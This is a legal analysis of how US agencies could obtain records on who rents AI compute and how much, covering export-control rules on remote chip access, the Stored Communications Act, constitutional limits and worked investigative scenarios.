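BIS advised companies in 2009 that providing computing capacity over a network was not subject to export rules, and it reaffirmed that view in 2014, according to Legal 500's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule On Remote Access To Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). BIS reasoned that the provider sends the user no goods, software or technology. BIS also supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill to extend export controls to cloud access. The House passed the bill in January 2026, as Li reports in *US extends AI chip controls to cloud access*, but it has not become law. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) cites this history as a reason to doubt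 that the existing statute supports all of the interim final rule. A company challenging the rule could argue that BIS's support for the bill suggests it lacked the power to control remote access under existing law.

BIS can answer that the rule still regulates chips. Export rules have long depended on what a buyer will do with an item, and under them a change of use within a foreign country is a transfer that may need a license. This argument is good against a supplier shipping new chips, but weaker against an operator that signs a new customer for chips it installed two years ago. The Export Control Reform Act exempts BIS from most of the usual law on judicial review of agencies, so the first real test may come when BIS tries to penalize someone.

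BIS also maintains that a 2023 export rule already required a license when a Chinese company was to use more than half of a data center's computing power, and it advises violators to report themselves voluntarily. These reports may give BIS many customer records without a subpoena, because a data center reporting a violation would have to show who rented its chips and how many. Operators that already provide a significant volume of computing power to restricted companies have until February 17, 2027, to obtain a license, and their applications would presumably identify those customers. BIS has not defined "significant" for this purpose.

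### Who holds the records, and how BIS could get them

| Holder | Records | Route for BIS |
|---|---|---|
| American chip or server supplier | Sales records and its file on the data center's customer checks | Request for records it must keep, then a subpoena that a court can enforce |
| Foreign data center company | Customer list, ownership checks, number of chips each customer can use | Direct request for records it must keep, backed by the threat of losing access to chips |
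| American cloud company with a data center abroad | The same | Subpoena for basic subscriber information, but a section 2703(d) order for detailed usage |
| Data center inside the United States | Customer and usage records | Subpoena if relevant to an export investigation, within the SCA's limits |

The new rule doesn't cover computing power that a Chinese company rents from a data center inside the United States, because nobody has exported the chips. BIS therefore has better access to information about customers of data centers in a country like Portugal than about customers of data centers in the United States.

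The chip supplier's file may be the easiest source. The SCA lets a cloud company give the supplier the results of its customer checks, because the supplier is not a government. The supplier doesn't provide a computing service to those customers, so the Act probably doesn't restrict what the supplier gives BIS. BIS could obtain some customer information this way that it could not ask the cloud company to volunteer. No court has considered the point, and a customer could argue that the government had arranged the transfer to avoid the Act.

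The file will rarely contain usage logs, because a supplier only needs to know whether a data center serves restricted companies above the threshold. But Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer observes that operators will need some way to measure each customer's capacity to be sure they comply. Once operators record those measurements, BIS can try to obtain them.

### How far does the Fourth Amendment protect compute records?

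Lu argues that customers have little constitutional protection for usage metrics and much more for encrypted content. Compute purchased, usage logs and similar records resemble the dialed numbers in *Smith v. Maryland*, because the provider receives them in the ordinary course of business and uses them for its own purposes. Encrypted training data is different because the customer has deliberately acted to keep everyone out, including the provider. Lu compares encryption to a locked or opaque container, which courts have long protected.

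The law professor Orin Kerr disputed that comparison in 2001. He argued that encrypting a message is like translating it into another language, which creates no right to stop the police from working out what it means. Lu replies that nobody can guess a modern encryption key from general knowledge, and that the Supreme Court has since given much more weight to how people use technology.

The *Chatrie* ruling came after Lu's article and strengthens the argument about content, because the Court's comparison of Location History to stored documents did not depend on encryption. It may slightly weaken the argument about metrics. A monthly total of chip-hours is probably still unprotected, but a customer would have a better case for protecting a log detailed enough to reveal what kind of model someone is training or when each researcher works.

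Lu's distinction also depends on who does the searching. The Fourth Amendment restricts the government, not private companies, but a company that searches on the government's behalf can become its agent. In *United States v. Miller* (2020), a federal appeals court held that Google had not become a government agent when it scanned files for images of child abuse, because the law required it to report what it found but not to search. The 2024 proposal covered only training runs that a provider knew about, so Lu thinks it would not have turned providers into government agents. A rule requiring them to inspect customers' training data probably would.

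Providers could also object under the First Amendment. Lu expects courts to uphold a duty to report plain facts, such as how many chips ran for how long. But a duty to assess whether a customer's model is dangerous would make the provider express an opinion, which courts examine more strictly. Lu also argues that the government may not force a provider to write software that breaks its own encryption. That claim is less certain, since many courts protect code that expresses ideas but not code that only performs a function, and no court resolved the question in the 2016 dispute between the FBI and Apple over a locked iPhone.

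The provider's Fourth Amendment rights may matter more in practice than the customer's. The Los Angeles motels and Airbnb won by asserting their own rights in their business records, and a compute provider could do the same for its customer list, which would be valuable to competitors.

### A criminal fraud inquiry

A start-up tells investors that it spent $12 million renting 2,000 H100s from the Ohio firm for three months to train a medical model. A former engineer tells prosecutors that the start-up rented 16 chips and copied a free model.

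The prosecutor first sends a preservation letter, then a grand jury subpoena for the account holder's name, the start date, the login times and the payment card details. The engineer's statement supplies the specific facts needed for a section 2703(d) order, which the prosecutor uses to obtain the invoices and hourly usage logs. If these show 16 chips in use instead of 2,000, they are strong evidence of the fraud. The prosecutor can also seek a warrant for the model's weights, so that an expert can compare them with the free model. If the Ohio firm holds only encrypted weights, the prosecutor can demand a readable copy from the start-up, because a corporation has no right against self-incrimination.

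Existing law handles this request well. The only real uncertainty is whether the subpoena alone could have obtained the number of chips.

### A counterintelligence inquiry

The FBI suspects that a foreign intelligence service is behind a Delaware company renting 500 chips from the same firm, but has no evidence of a crime yet.

A national security letter to the Ohio firm might produce the company's name, address and length of service. But the firm offers no email or messaging, so it could argue that the statute for communication companies doesn't cover it. Even if the firm complied, agents could not properly use the letter to obtain chip counts or usage logs. With a separate letter to the company's bank, they could find out what the company paid the firm and estimate how much computing it bought. The surviving business records power doesn't cover cloud firms. Agents could not target the company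 under section 702 because it is incorporated in Delaware, though the government might already be collecting the messages of its handler abroad.

The FBI could ask the foreign intelligence court for a search order if it had probable cause to believe that the company was an agent of a foreign power. Without that, agents would do better to look for a possible crime, such as secretly acting for a foreign government or evading sanctions, because a criminal investigation would make a subpoena and a section 2703(d) order available. The FBI might hesitate to open one, because evidence from a criminal case can end up in open court. In a spying case, it may therefore need much stronger evidence to get usage logs that a fraud prosecutor could obtain in a week.

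### A suspected export violation abroad

A Texas company ships 1,600 H100s to a data center in Portugal. BIS hears that an Irish reseller is renting 900 of them to a Chinese company's subsidiary. Those 900 chips have an aggregate TPP of about 14.2 million, which is over the threshold.

BIS first asks the Texas company for the sales records and its file on the data center's customer checks. If the company refuses, BIS can subpoena it. The file may show that the data center listed the Irish reseller as a customer and never asked who was behind it. BIS then asks the Portuguese operator how many chips the reseller's customers can use. European privacy law may limit what the operator can send if the records name individuals. But if the operator doesn't answer, its suppliers will find it hard to ship more chips, and BIS can notify them individually that they need a license.

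The inquiry gets harder if the data center belongs to an American cloud company, because the SCA then applies even though the records are in Portugal. BIS can subpoena the subscriber's name and payment details, and arguably the number of chips. It needs a section 2703(d) order for hourly logs, which means bringing in prosecutors. They could seek the order only if the violation may have been willful and therefore a crime.

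### Routine monitoring without suspicion

Suppose an agency wants every American compute provider to send it a monthly list of customers who used more than a certain amount of computing power, with the chip types and hours each used. The agency doesn't suspect anyone, but it wants to notice a dangerous training run before anyone reports one.

Section 2703(d) orders, warrants and grand jury subpoenas require a possible crime to investigate, and national security letters and foreign intelligence orders must specify a particular person, account or other specific term. An administrative subpoena requires no suspicion, but the agency must have a law to enforce. No general federal statute limits how much computing an American customer may rent. The Stored Communications Act would also restrict the subpoena to basic subscriber information.

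A reporting regulation would avoid the need for thousands of subpoenas but would face the objection that Salgado and Litt raised in 2024. Section 705 of the Defense Production Act is the closest existing power and could support a survey of each provider's chips and total capacity. But it is older and more general than the SCA, so it probably can't override the SCA's ban on reporting named customers, and it may soon lapse. A monthly demand for all records would also closely resemble the ordinance that a judge blocked in Airbnb's case.

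The agency could collect totals today from willing providers. Under the Justice Department's reading of the SCA, the Ohio firm may report that 14 customers each used more than a million chip-hours last quarter, as long as it doesn't identify them. The agency would then learn how common large training runs are, but not which customers to ask about them.

For the government to get customers' names, Congress would have to create an exception to the SCA for specified records, such as the customer's identity and owners, the type and number of chips, and the hours of use. Congress would also need to specify which agency receives the records, what the agency may use them for and how long it may keep them. The constitutional problems would be smaller if the law covered only measurable facts and providers could take an objection to a neutral decision-maker before facing a penalty.

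The law would also need a threshold high enough that crossing it gives the government some reason for interest, as with large cash transactions. Ten million H100-hours in a quarter, for example, is about 4,600 chips running continuously, and a provider could calculate a customer's usage from its bills without looking at anyone's data. Customers could try to stay below the threshold by splitting a job among several firms or shell companies, a weakness Lu also notes. The agency would then have to match customers across providers by ownership, which requires more personal information and makes a leak more harmful.

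A law could instead require providers to keep these records and let officials demand them for particular customers. This would fit the SCA's existing tiers and leave most customers' records with the provider, but the agency would first have to hear about a worrying training run from someone else.
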